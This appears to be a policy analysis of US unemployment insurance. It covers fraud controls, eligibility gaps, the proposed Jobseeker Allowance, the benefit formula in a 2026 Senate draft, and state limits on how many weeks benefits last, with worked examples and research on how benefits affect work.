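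Sharing data between states can make the choice easier, because a computer can compare records within hours without most claimants noticing. It would have caught some crude thefts in 2020. The inspector general found one Social Security number on claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid. In 2022 the same office identified over $45 billion in potentially fraudulent payments linked to suspicious email addresses or to Social Security numbers that belonged to dead people or federal prisoners or were used to file in several states.

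The main tool for checking claims is the Integrity Data Hub, which the state agencies' national association runs. A state submits its claims and learns whether the same details have appeared elsewhere. A separate federal database, the National Directory of New Hires, shows whether a claimant has started a job. But a match is only a reason to investigate. If two states receive claims under one Social Security number, the hub cannot identify the number's real owner. Neither tool can show whether a freelance designer has really lost work.

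### Fraud controls in 2026

Improper payments made up 14.9% of unemployment benefits in fiscal year 2025, or about $5.6 billion, according to Federal News Network. That rate is well below the pandemic peak but still high. The Congressional Research Service notes that it has been above 10% in 14 of the past 18 years, so PUA cannot explain most of the problem. Improper payments often go to people who keep claiming for a week or two after starting a job, or who lack a proper record of their job search.

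In 2023 the Labor Department began offering states a service that lets claimants prove their identity at a post office, which helps those who cannot get through an online check. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the Labor Secretary full access to state unemployment records, as far as the law allows. This access could help investigators find thefts that cross state lines, but it also puts more personal data in one place.

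Congress has been slower, and the two House bills to give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring charges had not become law by mid-July 2026. The five-year limit began to run out in March 2025 for the earliest cases, and the pandemic programmes ended in September 2021. The Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a legislature cannot revive a criminal case after its time limit has passed, so an extension enacted now would come too late for most of these crimes. It could still help with civil claims, and prosecutors can also use charges with longer limits, such as bank fraud.

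There is little evidence on AI-generated identities, which are not broken out in any of the main fraud estimates. Most pandemic thieves had little need for them because real stolen details worked. The closest evidence comes from banking, where the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, including altered or invented identity documents. The same methods could defeat a selfie check at an unemployment agency. Data matching might expose an invented person with no valid Social Security number, but it would be less useful against an AI-generated face attached to a real person's stolen details.

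### Whether benefits should wait for better controls

Critics of expanding unemployment insurance argue that Congress should fix the system's controls before adding money. If the current improper payment rate held, each extra $10 billion in benefits would lead to roughly $1.5 billion in improper payments. Higher weekly benefits would also make each stolen identity worth more to fraudsters.

Supporters can reply that waiting is also risky, because the worst fraud came through a programme that Congress improvised in a crisis, and Congress could improvise again. Congress also slowed the repairs by cutting aid to states in the 2023 debt-ceiling deal, which GAO said had harmed future fraud prevention, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

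The reply is strong for regular benefits, where employers' records would still provide a check. It is weaker for the Jobseeker Allowance, which would require no past earnings under Wyden's 2025 bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*. A thief with the details of a jobless adult with a modest income could try to collect $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500. The bill would require proof of earlier income only for a larger payment during high unemployment.

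Under the 2025 bill, people who lied to claim the allowance would lose further payments and could face prosecution. States would have to waive overpayments that did not involve fraud when repayment would be unfair, and could not collect a disputed debt before offering the claimant a hearing. These rules would guard against a repeat of what happened in Michigan, but they deal with errors after the money has been paid. The bill's section on the allowance required no data matching or specific identity check.

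The U.S. Senate draft of 2026 has no integrity section. Wyden's 2024 bill with Mike Crapo would largely have filled that gap. It would have required every state to check claims against the new-hires directory and prison records, and to look for fraud using a system such as the Integrity Data Hub. It would also have set a ten-year limit for prosecutions. In return, it would have let states cancel pandemic overpayments that did not involve fraud, and required them to do so in some cases where collection was unfair. A state could have kept 5% of the overpaid regular benefits it recovered, but only if its law allowed waivers.

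The National Employment Law Project welcomed the protection against unfair repayment demands. It objected to the longer time limit and to letting agencies keep recovered money that would otherwise return to the fund that pays benefits. The second objection has some merit, because an agency that keeps part of what it collects has a reason to pursue people who made honest mistakes.

The bill lapsed in January 2025, but its data-matching rules have support in both parties. The Republican Stop Unemployment Fraud Act of March 2026 would require checks against the same databases. It would also write identity checks into law and make states verify each claimant's job search every week, adding to staff workloads. Wyden could add the matching rules to his draft without changing who qualifies for benefits.

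## Who qualifies for benefits and who is left out

Most unemployed Americans receive no unemployment benefits, even when state agencies are working normally. In August 2025, about 1.9 million people were claiming regular state benefits and 7.4 million were unemployed, according to Labor Department figures. The recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, was therefore roughly 26%.

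The share of unemployed people who receive benefits varies widely between states. Pew Research Center calculated that in March 2020 it ranged from 7.6% in Florida to 65.9% in Massachusetts, with a national rate of 29%. Part of the gap comes from how long states pay benefits. Florida stopped after 12 weeks at the time, so many people there had run out of benefits but were still unemployed.

The 26% rate is a share of all unemployed people, including those who never applied for benefits, so it does not mean that states turn down three quarters of applicants. Only about half of the unemployed in 2025 had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Most of the others had quit, were looking for work after a break, or were looking for their first job, and Congress never designed regular UI for most of them.

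### The tests a claimant must pass

To qualify, a person must have done covered work, meaning work for an employer that has to report wages and pay unemployment tax. This rules out most self-employed people. Federal law also lets states leave out some employees, including church staff, workers on small farms and students employed by their own college.

The claimant must then have earned enough in the base period. California accepts someone who earned $1,300 in a single quarter. Florida requires at least $3,400 in total, with wages in at least two quarters, and the total must be at least one and a half times the wages in the highest-paid quarter. Florida's rule is meant to exclude people who have worked only briefly, but it can also exclude someone who has held a steady job for months.

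The job must also have ended for a reason the state accepts, such as a layoff. Someone who quit usually needs "good cause", which in many states must be connected with the employer, so a parent who leaves because child care fell through may get nothing. States also deny benefits to people fired for misconduct. Poor performance is usually not misconduct, so an employee who tried hard but worked too slowly can often collect benefits.

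Finally, claimants must be able to work, available for work and looking for it in every week of the claim. Some states expect them to be available for full-time work even if they have always worked part-time.

### How the base period can decide a claim

Suppose someone starts a job in October 2026, earns $9,000 a quarter and files for benefits after a layoff in May 2027. The usual base period is the first four of the last five completed quarters, so it would run from January to December 2026 and exclude wages earned from January to March 2027.

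| Quarter | Wages | Counted in the usual base period | Counted if the base period includes the latest quarter |
|---|---:|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $0 | Yes | No |
| April–June 2026 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| July–September 2026 | $0 | Yes | Yes |
| October–December 2026 | $9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| January–March 2027 | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| **Wages counted** | | **$9,000 in one quarter** | **$18,000 in two quarters** |

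A state that requires wages in two quarters would reject this worker under the usual base period but accept them if it counted the latest completed quarter. Neither method counts wages from April and May 2027. The worker could also qualify by filing again in July, when the usual base period moves forward by a quarter. By then they would have gone several weeks without benefits, and they might not know that a second application could succeed.

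Most states already let people who don't qualify under the usual base period use a more recent one. In 2009 Congress offered states a share of $7 billion for adopting this and other reforms, and 40 states and the District of Columbia had such a rule by January 2013. The effect seems to have been modest. *Do Alternative Base Periods Increase Unemployment Insurance Receipt Among Low-Educated Unemployed Workers?* (Gould-Werth and Shaefer, 2013) found no overall increase in the share of these workers who received benefits, though the share rose by 2.8 percentage points among those who worked part-time.

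The 2026 U.S. Senate draft would extend the rule to every state. It also keeps a section on minimum past employment, which could matter more for the worker in the example. In the 2025 bill, according to the Office of Senator Bennet, that section would have required states to cover anyone who earned at least $1,000 in their best quarter and $1,500 over the whole base period. Under those thresholds, the worker's $9,000 from a single quarter would be enough, and states could no longer require wages in a second quarter. The base-period rule would then mainly help people with even shorter records, such as someone hired in January 2027 who earned no wages in 2026.

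### People who never apply

Many unemployed people never apply for benefits. In a 2018 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, 77% of unemployed people who had worked in the previous year had not applied since leaving their last job. About three in five of those said they had not applied because they did not think they were eligible. Some were surely right, but the survey did not measure actual eligibility.

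Auray, Fuller and Lkhagvasuren (2019), in *Unemployment Insurance Take-up Rates in an Equilibrium Search Model*, estimated that 23% of eligible people did not collect benefits in an average year between 1989 and 2012. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Equitable Growth, a research center that studies inequality, cites confusion about the rules and a complicated application as reasons eligible people do not claim benefits.

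If that share still holds, about 34% of unemployed people are eligible for benefits and 26% collect them. Even if every eligible person applied, about 66% of unemployed people would still not receive benefits, because the rules exclude them or they have used up their benefits. Covering them would require a change in the law.

### Whom PUA reached

Congress made such a change in 2020 with PUA. The programme was only for people who could not get regular unemployment benefits, so nearly all of its genuine recipients would otherwise have received none. They included the self-employed, people who had worked too little to qualify for regular benefits, and people whose job offers fell through because of COVID-19.

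Nobody has a reliable count of the people who received Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). In August 2020 states reported more than 14 million continuing PUA claims, but the Government Accountability Office warned that the weekly numbers did not count individuals. States were paying many weeks of benefits retroactively, so a person who received six weeks at once could appear as six claims. Fraud also inflated the figures. By the summer of 2021 the backlog was smaller, and the Century Foundation estimated that about 4.2 million people would lose PUA when it expired in September.

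Twenty-two states ended some or all of the pandemic benefits early, in June 2021, which let economists compare them with states that kept paying. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube, Jahnke and colleagues, 2021) tracked the bank accounts of people who had been receiving benefits. By early August, the cut-off had reduced their benefits by an average of $278 a week, raised their earnings by only $14 a week and lowered their spending by $145 a week. It increased employment by 4.4 percentage points, but most of the people who lost benefits were still without a job.

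The study covered people on all the pandemic programmes, including some who had qualified through an ordinary job, so the effect on freelancers alone may have differed. After September 2021, unemployment insurance again excluded self-employed people in every state.

### Part-time workers and people who quit

The 2026 draft would stop states from refusing benefits to people only because they want part-time work. Claimants would have to look for jobs of at least 20 hours a week, or half their usual hours in the base period if that is less. Someone who used to work 30 hours a week could limit the search to jobs of 15 hours or more. The 2025 bill set the minimum at half of usual hours, so the 20-hour option would help people who used to work more than 40 hours.

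The draft would also protect people who find a few hours of work while claiming, by requiring states to ignore earnings of up to a third of the weekly benefit. For example, if a claimant with a $300 benefit earned $150 in a week, the state would ignore $100 of it. If the state deducted the other $50 in full, the claimant would receive a $250 benefit and have $400 altogether. States already ignore some earnings, but many ignore less than this, so a short shift can leave the claimant little better off.

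The 2025 bill would have required states to accept several reasons for quitting, including a family member's illness, the loss of child care, an unusual risk to health or safety, harassment, domestic violence, and the relocation of the worker's or a spouse's workplace. The 2026 draft has sections with the same titles.

The published examples do not include a pay cut or a demotion. This could matter if an employer keeps a worker on but gives the best-paid part of the job to an AI system. Some states already treat a large pay cut as good cause to quit, but the outcome can depend on the size of the cut and how the worker responds. A worker who accepts the new terms for several months may find it harder to argue that they were intolerable.

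### Gig workers and the "ABC test"

Gig workers can get regular UI if the state decides that they are employees. Many states base this decision mainly on how much control the company has over the worker, which can lead to long disputes. In March 2020, for example, New York's highest court ruled that a courier who worked for the delivery app Postmates in 2015 had been an employee for unemployment insurance purposes.

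The 2025 bill would have required every state to use the "ABC test". A worker would count as an employee unless the company could show all of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control
- B: the work falls outside the company's usual business
- C: the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind

Part B is the hardest for a ride-hailing company to meet, because driving passengers looks very much like its usual business. Some freelancers would also count as employees. A translator who takes regular assignments from a translation agency would probably be the agency's employee, even with other clients. A designer who makes one logo for a bakery would probably remain independent, because bakeries do not normally design logos.

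Many states already use some form of the ABC test for unemployment insurance, though some have a looser part B that companies can meet by showing that the work is done off their premises. A uniform federal rule would be especially difficult for California because voters there exempted drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps in a 2020 ballot measure, which the legislature cannot repeal on its own. Unless Congress included the same exemption, California would have to change that law or risk its employers losing their FUTA credit.

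Companies would owe unemployment tax on any worker who became an employee, and some might respond by offering less work. California extended its ABC test to most labour law in January 2020, then exempted freelance writers, translators and several other professions that September after many complained of losing clients. Palagashvili and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification* that the change reduced self-employment in affected occupations by about 10% and total employment in them by about 4%. The study comes from the Mercatus Center, which favours lighter regulation. It covers part of the pandemic, so the estimate may include some jobs lost to COVID-19. A test that applied only to unemployment insurance would also cost companies much less than California's law, which gave workers rights such as overtime pay.

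### The Jobseeker Allowance

The Jobseeker Allowance is meant for people who would still fall outside regular UI. The 2025 bill would pay them $250 a week, rising with inflation, for 26 weeks in normal times and longer when unemployment was high. The amount may have changed since then, as neither the Senate Finance Committee's announcement of the 2026 draft nor Blake's article gives a figure.

To qualify under the 2025 bill, a person had to be unemployed or partially unemployed, able and available to work, and actively looking. Claimants also had to be at least 19 (18 for young people from foster care) or have finished high school. Their income had to be below the maximum wage subject to Social Security tax, which is $184,500 in 2026 and would exclude very few people.

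The allowance would also top up small state benefits. Someone entitled to $180 a week from the state would get another $70. Even claimants on Mississippi's $235 maximum could have received $15 a week more if they met the income limit. People looking for less than 20 hours of work a week could get at most half the allowance.

The allowance would cover more situations than PUA did, because claimants would not have to show that a particular cause had put them out of work. But it would usually pay freelancers less. PUA based payments on past income, whereas the allowance would give a designer who used to earn $1,000 a week the same $250 as a school leaver.

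The 2025 bill made an exception when unemployment was above 7.5%. Self-employed people with records of past income could then claim a supplement that brought their total to about 75% of their average earnings in the latest tax year. The designer would get $750 a week.

### Graduates who are never hired and freelancers who lose clients

Casselman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that labour experts warn UI is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk from AI. A company can reduce its workforce without laying anyone off by hiring fewer beginners. Beginners who are never hired have no wages in the base period and have not lost a job.

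Some evidence suggests that this has been happening. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the employment records of 285,000 US companies. At companies that adopted generative AI, the number of junior employees fell compared with other companies, mainly because they hired fewer of them, while senior employment kept growing. Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the comparison does not prove that AI was the cause.

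After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the online marketplace Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, according to *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024). Those figures reflect AI systems much weaker than the ones now in use. These freelancers could not have claimed regular UI even if their income had fallen far more.

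The Jobseeker Allowance would help many people in both groups. NELP supports it partly because it would cover recent graduates, self-employed workers, and parents or caregivers returning to work. A graduate could claim it while looking for a first job. But a graduate who gave up on a software career and took a full-time job in a café would no longer be unemployed, so the allowance would not make up for the lower pay.

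It is also hard to tell when freelancers are unemployed, because their work seldom stops on a clear date. Suppose an illustrator loses three of her five clients, then receives $2,000 in one week for a month's work. If the state counts the money when it arrives, she may appear fully employed that week and unemployed for the next three. If the state spreads the money over the month, someone has to establish when she did the work. Congress or the Labor Department would need to set a rule that freelancers can follow and claims examiners can check.

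The 7.5% threshold is also badly suited to job losses concentrated in a few occupations. National unemployment was above that level from early 2009 until spring 2013 and for six months in 2020. If AI eliminated most freelance illustration work while other hiring stayed strong, illustrators would get the flat allowance but no supplement.

Congress could instead create a benefit specifically for people who lose work to AI. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, lists eligibility criteria among the difficulties of a stand-alone programme. An illustrator might know that a client stopped calling but be unable to prove that the client had switched to an image generator. The Jobseeker Allowance would avoid that problem by helping people regardless of why they lack work.

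### Paying people who made no contributions

Critics can object that insurance should go to people who have paid for it. Employers pay unemployment tax on their employees' wages, and in return those employees are covered if they lose their jobs. A first-time jobseeker has no taxed wages, and neither does a freelancer whose clients paid no unemployment tax, so paying them benefits would make the system look more like welfare.

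The federal government would pay for the entire allowance under the 2025 bill, so the objection is weaker than it would be if the money came from state trust funds. Most people who receive regular UI have not paid into the system directly either. Only Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania tax employees for it, although economists generally think employers pass much of their own tax on through lower wages. New entrants have had no chance to earn eligibility. Freelancers could in principle buy insurance, but it would be expensive because a voluntary scheme would mostly attract people who expected to lose work soon.

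Cost is a more serious problem. About 5.5 million unemployed people were not claiming regular benefits in August 2025. If half of them drew $250 a week at any one time, the allowance would cost about $36 billion a year, close to the total paid in regular UI benefits in fiscal year 2025. The actual cost could be lower because of the 26-week limit, or higher if the payment led more people to look for work or say they were looking.

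The allowance could also weaken the incentive to take a low-paid job. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a worker needs just over 34 hours to earn $250. The effect would be smaller in the many states with higher minimum wages. Claimants would still have to look for work, and officials would have to check that millions of people were doing so.

Supporters could answer some of these objections by narrowing the allowance. The 2025 bill's summary lists no test of savings or parental income, so a graduate living with wealthy parents could apparently get the full amount. It also lists no separate rule for people who quit without good cause or lost a job through misconduct. These people don't qualify for regular state benefits, but unless the law excluded them, they could claim $250 a week from the federal government.

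## How much the weekly benefit replaces

Workers approved for benefits still face a large drop in income. The replacement rate, the weekly benefit as a share of the worker's earlier weekly wage, is often about half for low-paid workers and much less for well-paid ones.

### How states set the payment

Many states calculate the weekly benefit from the quarter of the base period in which the claimant earned the most. California generally pays 1/26 of that quarter's wages, according to ustax.tools' *Unemployment Benefits Calculator 2026*. A quarter has 13 weeks, so this is half the worker's weekly wage. Alabama averages the wages from the two highest quarters before dividing by 26, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*. This gives a lower benefit to someone whose pay varied during the year.

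The state then caps the weekly benefit. The cap is $450 in California, which a worker reaches at a wage of $900 a week, and $275 in Alabama, which a worker reaches at $550. Someone who earned $2,000 a week therefore gets 22.5% of that wage in California and less than 14% in Alabama.

Some states raise the cap on weekly benefits automatically as wages grow. Iowa recalculates its cap each July as a percentage of the average weekly wage, with a higher percentage for people with more dependents. The highest cap rose from $763 to $790 in July 2026, according to Iowa Workforce Development (2026). Other states fix the cap in dollars and rarely change it. Florida's has been $275 since 1998, while consumer prices have roughly doubled.

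Mississippi still has the lowest maximum weekly benefit, at $235. Washington State had the highest, at $1,152 for claims filed in the year to June 2026. *Unemployment Benefits by State*, a comparison on the job board NukeWorker, also lists $1,152 as the highest.

The national average payment in 2025 was between $450 and $500 a week. State averages differ almost as much as the caps do. For July to September 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Minimum Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA) Weekly Benefit Amount* lists averages of $266 in Florida, $375 in California and $704 in Hawaii. Florida's average is so close to its cap that most claimants there must receive the cap or just below it.

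The low payments can leave people poor even if they worked full-time before losing their jobs. *Unemployment Insurance Comparison of State Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency* (Pavosevich, 2023) found that the average benefit in 2022 was below the federal poverty level in eight states.

### The $600 supplement

In March 2020 Congress wanted people to be able to stay home without losing income. Many states' software could not calculate each person's full wage in time, so Congress chose one weekly sum for everybody. It picked $600 because that amount plus the average state benefit would replace 100% of the average national wage, according to Chicago Booth's *CARES Unemployment Payments Replaced Lost Wages, and Then Some*. At the time, state benefits averaged roughly $370 a week and wages roughly $970.

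But few people who lost their jobs had earned the average wage. In a state that replaced half of wages, a waiter who had earned $500 a week got $250 from the state and $600 from the federal government, or 170% of his old pay. In such a state, benefits exceeded previous pay for workers who had earned less than $1,200 a week, including most of those laid off by restaurants, hotels and shops. Several Republican senators foresaw this and proposed capping total benefits at a worker's previous pay, but their amendment failed in a 48–48 vote.

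Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, estimated how common such cases were by applying each state's benefit formula to survey data on workers' earnings. With the supplement, 76% of eligible workers could get more from unemployment benefits than from their old job, and the median replacement rate was 145%. These figures don't account for the health insurance and other job benefits that unemployed workers lose, or for the different tax treatment of wages and unemployment payments. After adjusting for both, the share who could get more from unemployment fell to 69% and the median replacement rate to 134%.

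The figure was slightly lower, at two thirds, in the first version of the paper, which NBER's *Unemployment Benefit Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (2020) summarises. In that version, a fifth of unemployed workers got at least double their lost earnings. A laid-off janitor could typically collect 158% of earlier pay, while a janitor who kept cleaning a hospital might get no raise.

The money supported spending. Farrell, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2020), in *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, followed Chase bank customers through the first months of the pandemic. Households on unemployment benefits spent about 10% more than before, while households with jobs spent about 10% less. In normal times, people cut their spending by about 7% when they start benefits. People waiting for a delayed payment in 2020 cut theirs by 20%, which suggests that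 the benefits, rather than a general change in habits, explain the increase.

When the $600 weekly supplement ended in July 2020, the replacement rate for a median-income worker fell by nearly 90 percentage points, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Analysis Finds Massive Drop in Wage Replacement Rates*. Restoring the full $600 would have returned the rate to 138%, so the state benefit alone replaced about half of that worker's wages. Congress eventually settled on $300. In a state that replaced half of wages, this lowered the break-even wage, at which benefits equal former pay, from $1,200 to $600 a week.

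### The formula in the 2026 draft

Under the U.S. Senate draft, the weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the claimant's highest-quarter earnings divided by 13, up to the state's maximum benefit. That maximum would have to be at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have to update it every year, so a legislature could no longer leave it unchanged for decades.

In a state with an average wage of $1,200 a week, the cap would have to be at least $800. A warehouse clerk on $600 a week earns $7,800 in a quarter. Dividing 75% of that ($5,850) by 13 weeks gives a weekly benefit of $450, or 75% of the clerk's wage. A financial analyst on $2,000 a week earns $26,000 in a quarter, and the same calculation gives $1,500. An $800 cap would reduce this to 40% of the analyst's wage.

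The table compares the draft with a typical present-day rule, which pays half of wages up to an assumed cap of $500.

| Earlier weekly wage | Half of wages, up to $500 | 2026 draft, up to $800 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $600 | $300 (50%) | $450 (75%) |
| $1,200 | $500 (42%) | $800 (67%) |
| $2,000 | $500 (25%) | $800 (40%) |
| $3,000 | $500 (17%) | $800 (27%) |

In a state that adopted only the minimum standards, the full 75% rate would apply to people who earned up to eight ninths of the average wage, which in the example is $1,067 a week, or about $55,000 a year. At that wage, 75% of earnings equals the maximum benefit, which is two thirds of the average wage. An average earner would therefore get two thirds of their wage, less than the headline figure of 75%.

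It overstates the gain even more for many of the office workers who worry about AI. The analyst would get $300 a week more than under the current rule, or $7,800 over 26 weeks, but the household would still have $1,200 a week less than before. The median software developer earned about $2,560 a week in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and an $800 benefit would replace only 31% of that.

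Some jobs exposed to AI pay modestly, however. The median customer service representative earned about $820 a week in 2024 and would get the full 75%, about $615. The draft would replace a much larger share of a call center worker's wages than of a programmer's.

The effect would also vary by state. Iowa's average weekly wage is about $1,215, close to the one in the example, and its cap would have to rise to about $810 even for people without dependents. California's average is above $1,600, so its cap would more than double, from $450 to at least $1,067, and the analyst's replacement rate there would rise from 22.5% to more than 53%. Washington already sets its cap at 63% of the average wage and would need to raise it by only about 6%.

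Using the best quarter favours people whose pay goes up and down. If a roofer earned $1,000 a week for one quarter and $500 a week for the other three, the benefit would be $750 a week, more than the roofer's average weekly pay of $625 over the year. The formula works against people with a short work record. If the clerk had worked only six weeks in the best quarter, the state would still divide by 13, and the benefit would be about $208. The Jobseeker Allowance might then top it up.

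### Extra money for dependents

Like the 2025 bill, the 2026 draft has a section on a dependents' allowance. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) would give claimants $25 a week for each dependent, an amount that would rise with inflation. Dependents would include children under 18, full-time students under 24, a disabled family member in the claimant's care, and a spouse who neither works nor claims benefits.

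About a dozen states already pay allowances for dependents, and Massachusetts pays the same $25 per child. The bill's allowance appears to be added to the regular benefit, so the state's cap would not reduce it. With two children and a spouse at home, the clerk would get $525 instead of $450, and the analyst $875 instead of $800. The flat sum would help the clerk proportionally more, raising the clerk's replacement rate from 75% to 87.5%.

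Who would pay for the allowance is less clear. The Office of Senator Bennet describes it as a federal benefit, but the text of the 2025 bill lets states take the money from their own unemployment funds, and the section appropriates no federal money for it.

### The emergency supplement

Section 118 of the 2026 draft is headed "Emergency enhanced unemployment compensation". Its counterpart in the 2025 bill would raise the 75% in the benefit formula to 100% during an emergency. The federal government would pay for the increase and the states' extra administrative costs. Other federal programmes, such as food assistance, could not count the extra money as income.

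This would avoid the main fault of the $600 supplement. The clerk would get $600 a week, exactly the old wage, instead of the $900 that the 2020 rules gave such a worker in a state that replaced half of wages. But the cap would still apply under the 2025 wording, so the analyst would stay at $800. In the example state, the most anyone could gain is $200 a week, for a worker whose earlier wage was $800. Workers who had earned more than $1,067 a week would gain nothing unless the state had chosen a higher cap.

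The conditions for triggering the higher rate look badly drafted. Under the 2025 bill, it would apply in a state whenever a federal public health emergency covered the state or the president had declared a major disaster or emergency there. Presidents declare dozens of disasters in a typical year, many of them floods or storms that affect a few counties. The bill does not limit the extra money to those counties or to people who lost work because of the disaster.

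The public health condition is even broader. The federal government declared the opioid crisis a nationwide public health emergency in October 2017 and was still renewing the declaration in 2025. Read literally, the bill would have kept the 100% rate in effect in every state for most of that time. To make section 118 also cover mass layoffs caused by AI, Congress would need to add a trigger based on unemployment.

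### Whether states could now pay a percentage

In July 2020 Senate Republicans proposed moving to a supplement that would bring total benefits to 70% of earlier wages. The national association of state agencies warned that most states would need eight to 20 weeks or longer to make the change. That was too slow for families whose $600 payments were about to stop.

The main difficulty for states was applying a new calculation to millions of open claims while more kept arriving. The arithmetic was less of a problem for ordinary claimants, because states already calculate their benefits from quarterly wages.

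If every state already used the draft's 75% formula, programmers could make the rate a setting that an official changes from 75 to 100 in an emergency. States would still have to recalculate existing claims, account separately for the federal share ($150 of the clerk's $600), and reverse the change when the emergency ended.

Several states have replaced their computer systems since 2020, so more of them could probably do this now. There seems to be no public count of how many can, and because modernization grants were cancelled, it is hard to assume that the rest have caught up. A trial run on old claims would show which states can do it, at little cost, but the 2025 section on the supplement does not require one.

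### Whether higher benefits keep people out of work

When unemployment benefits are higher, people look less hard for work or turn down more offers, as critics of generous benefits argue, but part of this effect can be useful. Someone with no savings may have to take the first job available, while a benefit gives them time to find one that suits their skills. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, estimated that about 60% of the extra time people spend unemployed when benefits rise comes from being less short of cash, and the rest from the weaker reward for working.

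*Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2020 changes as the largest expansion of federal unemployment benefits in US history. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2022), several of the same economists used bank records to study how job-finding changed when the $600 supplement ended in the summer of 2020 and when the $300 supplement began in January 2021. Because the supplements were flat, they raised benefits much more for low-paid workers relative to their old wages, which let the economists compare them with better-paid workers at the same moment. Larger supplements slowed the return to work, but far less than earlier research would have predicted.

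The states that cut off pandemic benefits in June 2021 provide a second test, and two studies of them seem at first to disagree. Coombs and colleagues used the bank records of more than 18,000 people who were on benefits in late April, and found that the cut-off raised employment by 4.4 percentage points. By early August, about 26% of these people had jobs in the states that ended benefits early, compared with 22% in the states that kept them. The cut-off reduced the share receiving benefits by about 35 percentage points, so only about one in eight of those who lost benefits found a job because of the cut-off.

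Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021), in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?*, made a similar comparison between states using the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found that the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into work rose by about two thirds after the early cut-off. They also found that the cut-off left more households struggling to pay their usual expenses.

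Much of the gap comes from what each study measured. Coombs and colleagues counted how many people had a job after several weeks, while Holzer, Hubbard and Strain measured the rate at which people moved into work each month. In relative terms, Coombs and colleagues found a rise of about a fifth. Their bank records also came from users of an app that gives low-income workers advances on their pay, all of whom had been on benefits since at least April. The government survey covered all kinds of unemployed people, including the newly unemployed, who tend to find work sooner. But it reached few unemployed people in each state, so its results are more subject to chance.

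Both studies are limited because the states that ended benefits early were nearly all Republican-led and differed from the others in their industries and their response to COVID-19. The Delta variant was also spreading that summer and may have affected hiring differently in the two groups.

Even the larger estimate implies a modest effect on the whole economy. Holzer, Hubbard and Strain calculated that national unemployment would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower in July and August 2021 if every state had ended the benefits in June. That is roughly half a million of the more than eight million people who were unemployed at the time. Neither study is consistent with the claim that benefits were the main reason people stayed out of work.

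Neither study is a good test of Wyden's formula, because many people in the early-ending states lost their whole benefit, not just the $300. The bank-record study of the two supplements comes closer, since it isolates the effect of payment size. But it covers temporary payments during a pandemic, when many people expected their old employer to call them back. A permanent increase during a strong job market could have a larger effect.

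Krueger and Meyer's 2002 review of the evidence, *Labor Supply Effects of Social Insurance*, suggested as a rough guide that a 10% higher benefit lengthens unemployment by about 5%. Raising benefits from 50% to 75% of wages is a 50% increase, which would imply spells about 25% longer. Pavosevich put the average time on benefits at 14.5 weeks in 2022, so the average could rise to about 18 weeks. The pandemic evidence points to a much smaller increase, and the effect of a permanent benefit probably lies between the two.

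The disincentive would be strongest for low-paid workers. Another job at $600 a week would pay the clerk $150 more than the benefit, or $3.75 an hour for a 40-hour week, before taxes and commuting costs. During an emergency, the same job would pay no more than the benefit. The analyst would earn $400 a week more than the benefit even after taking a 40% pay cut to $1,200 a week.

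## How many weeks benefits last

The usual limit on regular benefits is 26 weeks, and for about half a century before 2011 no state set a lower one. Then several states whose trust funds had run dry in the Great Recession shortened benefits to save money, and others followed in the 2020s, when unemployment was low. These states had the shortest limits in 2025:

| Longest regular benefits when unemployment is low | States |
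|---|---|
| 12 weeks | Arkansas, Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee |
| 14 weeks | Alabama, Georgia |
| 16 weeks | Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma |
| 20 weeks | Missouri, South Carolina |

Arizona and Idaho also limit benefits to fewer than 26 weeks when unemployment is low. Michigan cut its limit to 20 weeks in 2012 but raised it back to 26 in April 2025.

Short limits do the most harm where weekly payments are also small. Twelve weeks of benefits at Florida's maximum of $275 a week total $3,300. In Massachusetts, 26 weeks at the July 2025 maximum of $1,051 a week totaled about $27,300.

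### Limits that move with the unemployment rate

Several of these states use a sliding scale. Florida pays for 12 weeks when unemployment is 5% or lower and adds a week for each half point above that, up to 23 weeks. But it sets the limit once a year, based on the average rate from the previous July to September, so the limit stayed at 12 weeks throughout 2020 even though unemployment passed 13% that spring. It rose to 19 weeks in January 2021, long after many of the people laid off at the start of the pandemic had used up their state benefits.

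A worker with a short work record can also get fewer weeks than the state's maximum. Some states limit total benefits to a share of base-period wages, such as a third. If the warehouse clerk had earned $600 a week for only half of the base period, those wages would total $15,600, and a one-third limit would cap benefits at $5,200. At $300 a week, the benefits would run out after about 17 weeks.

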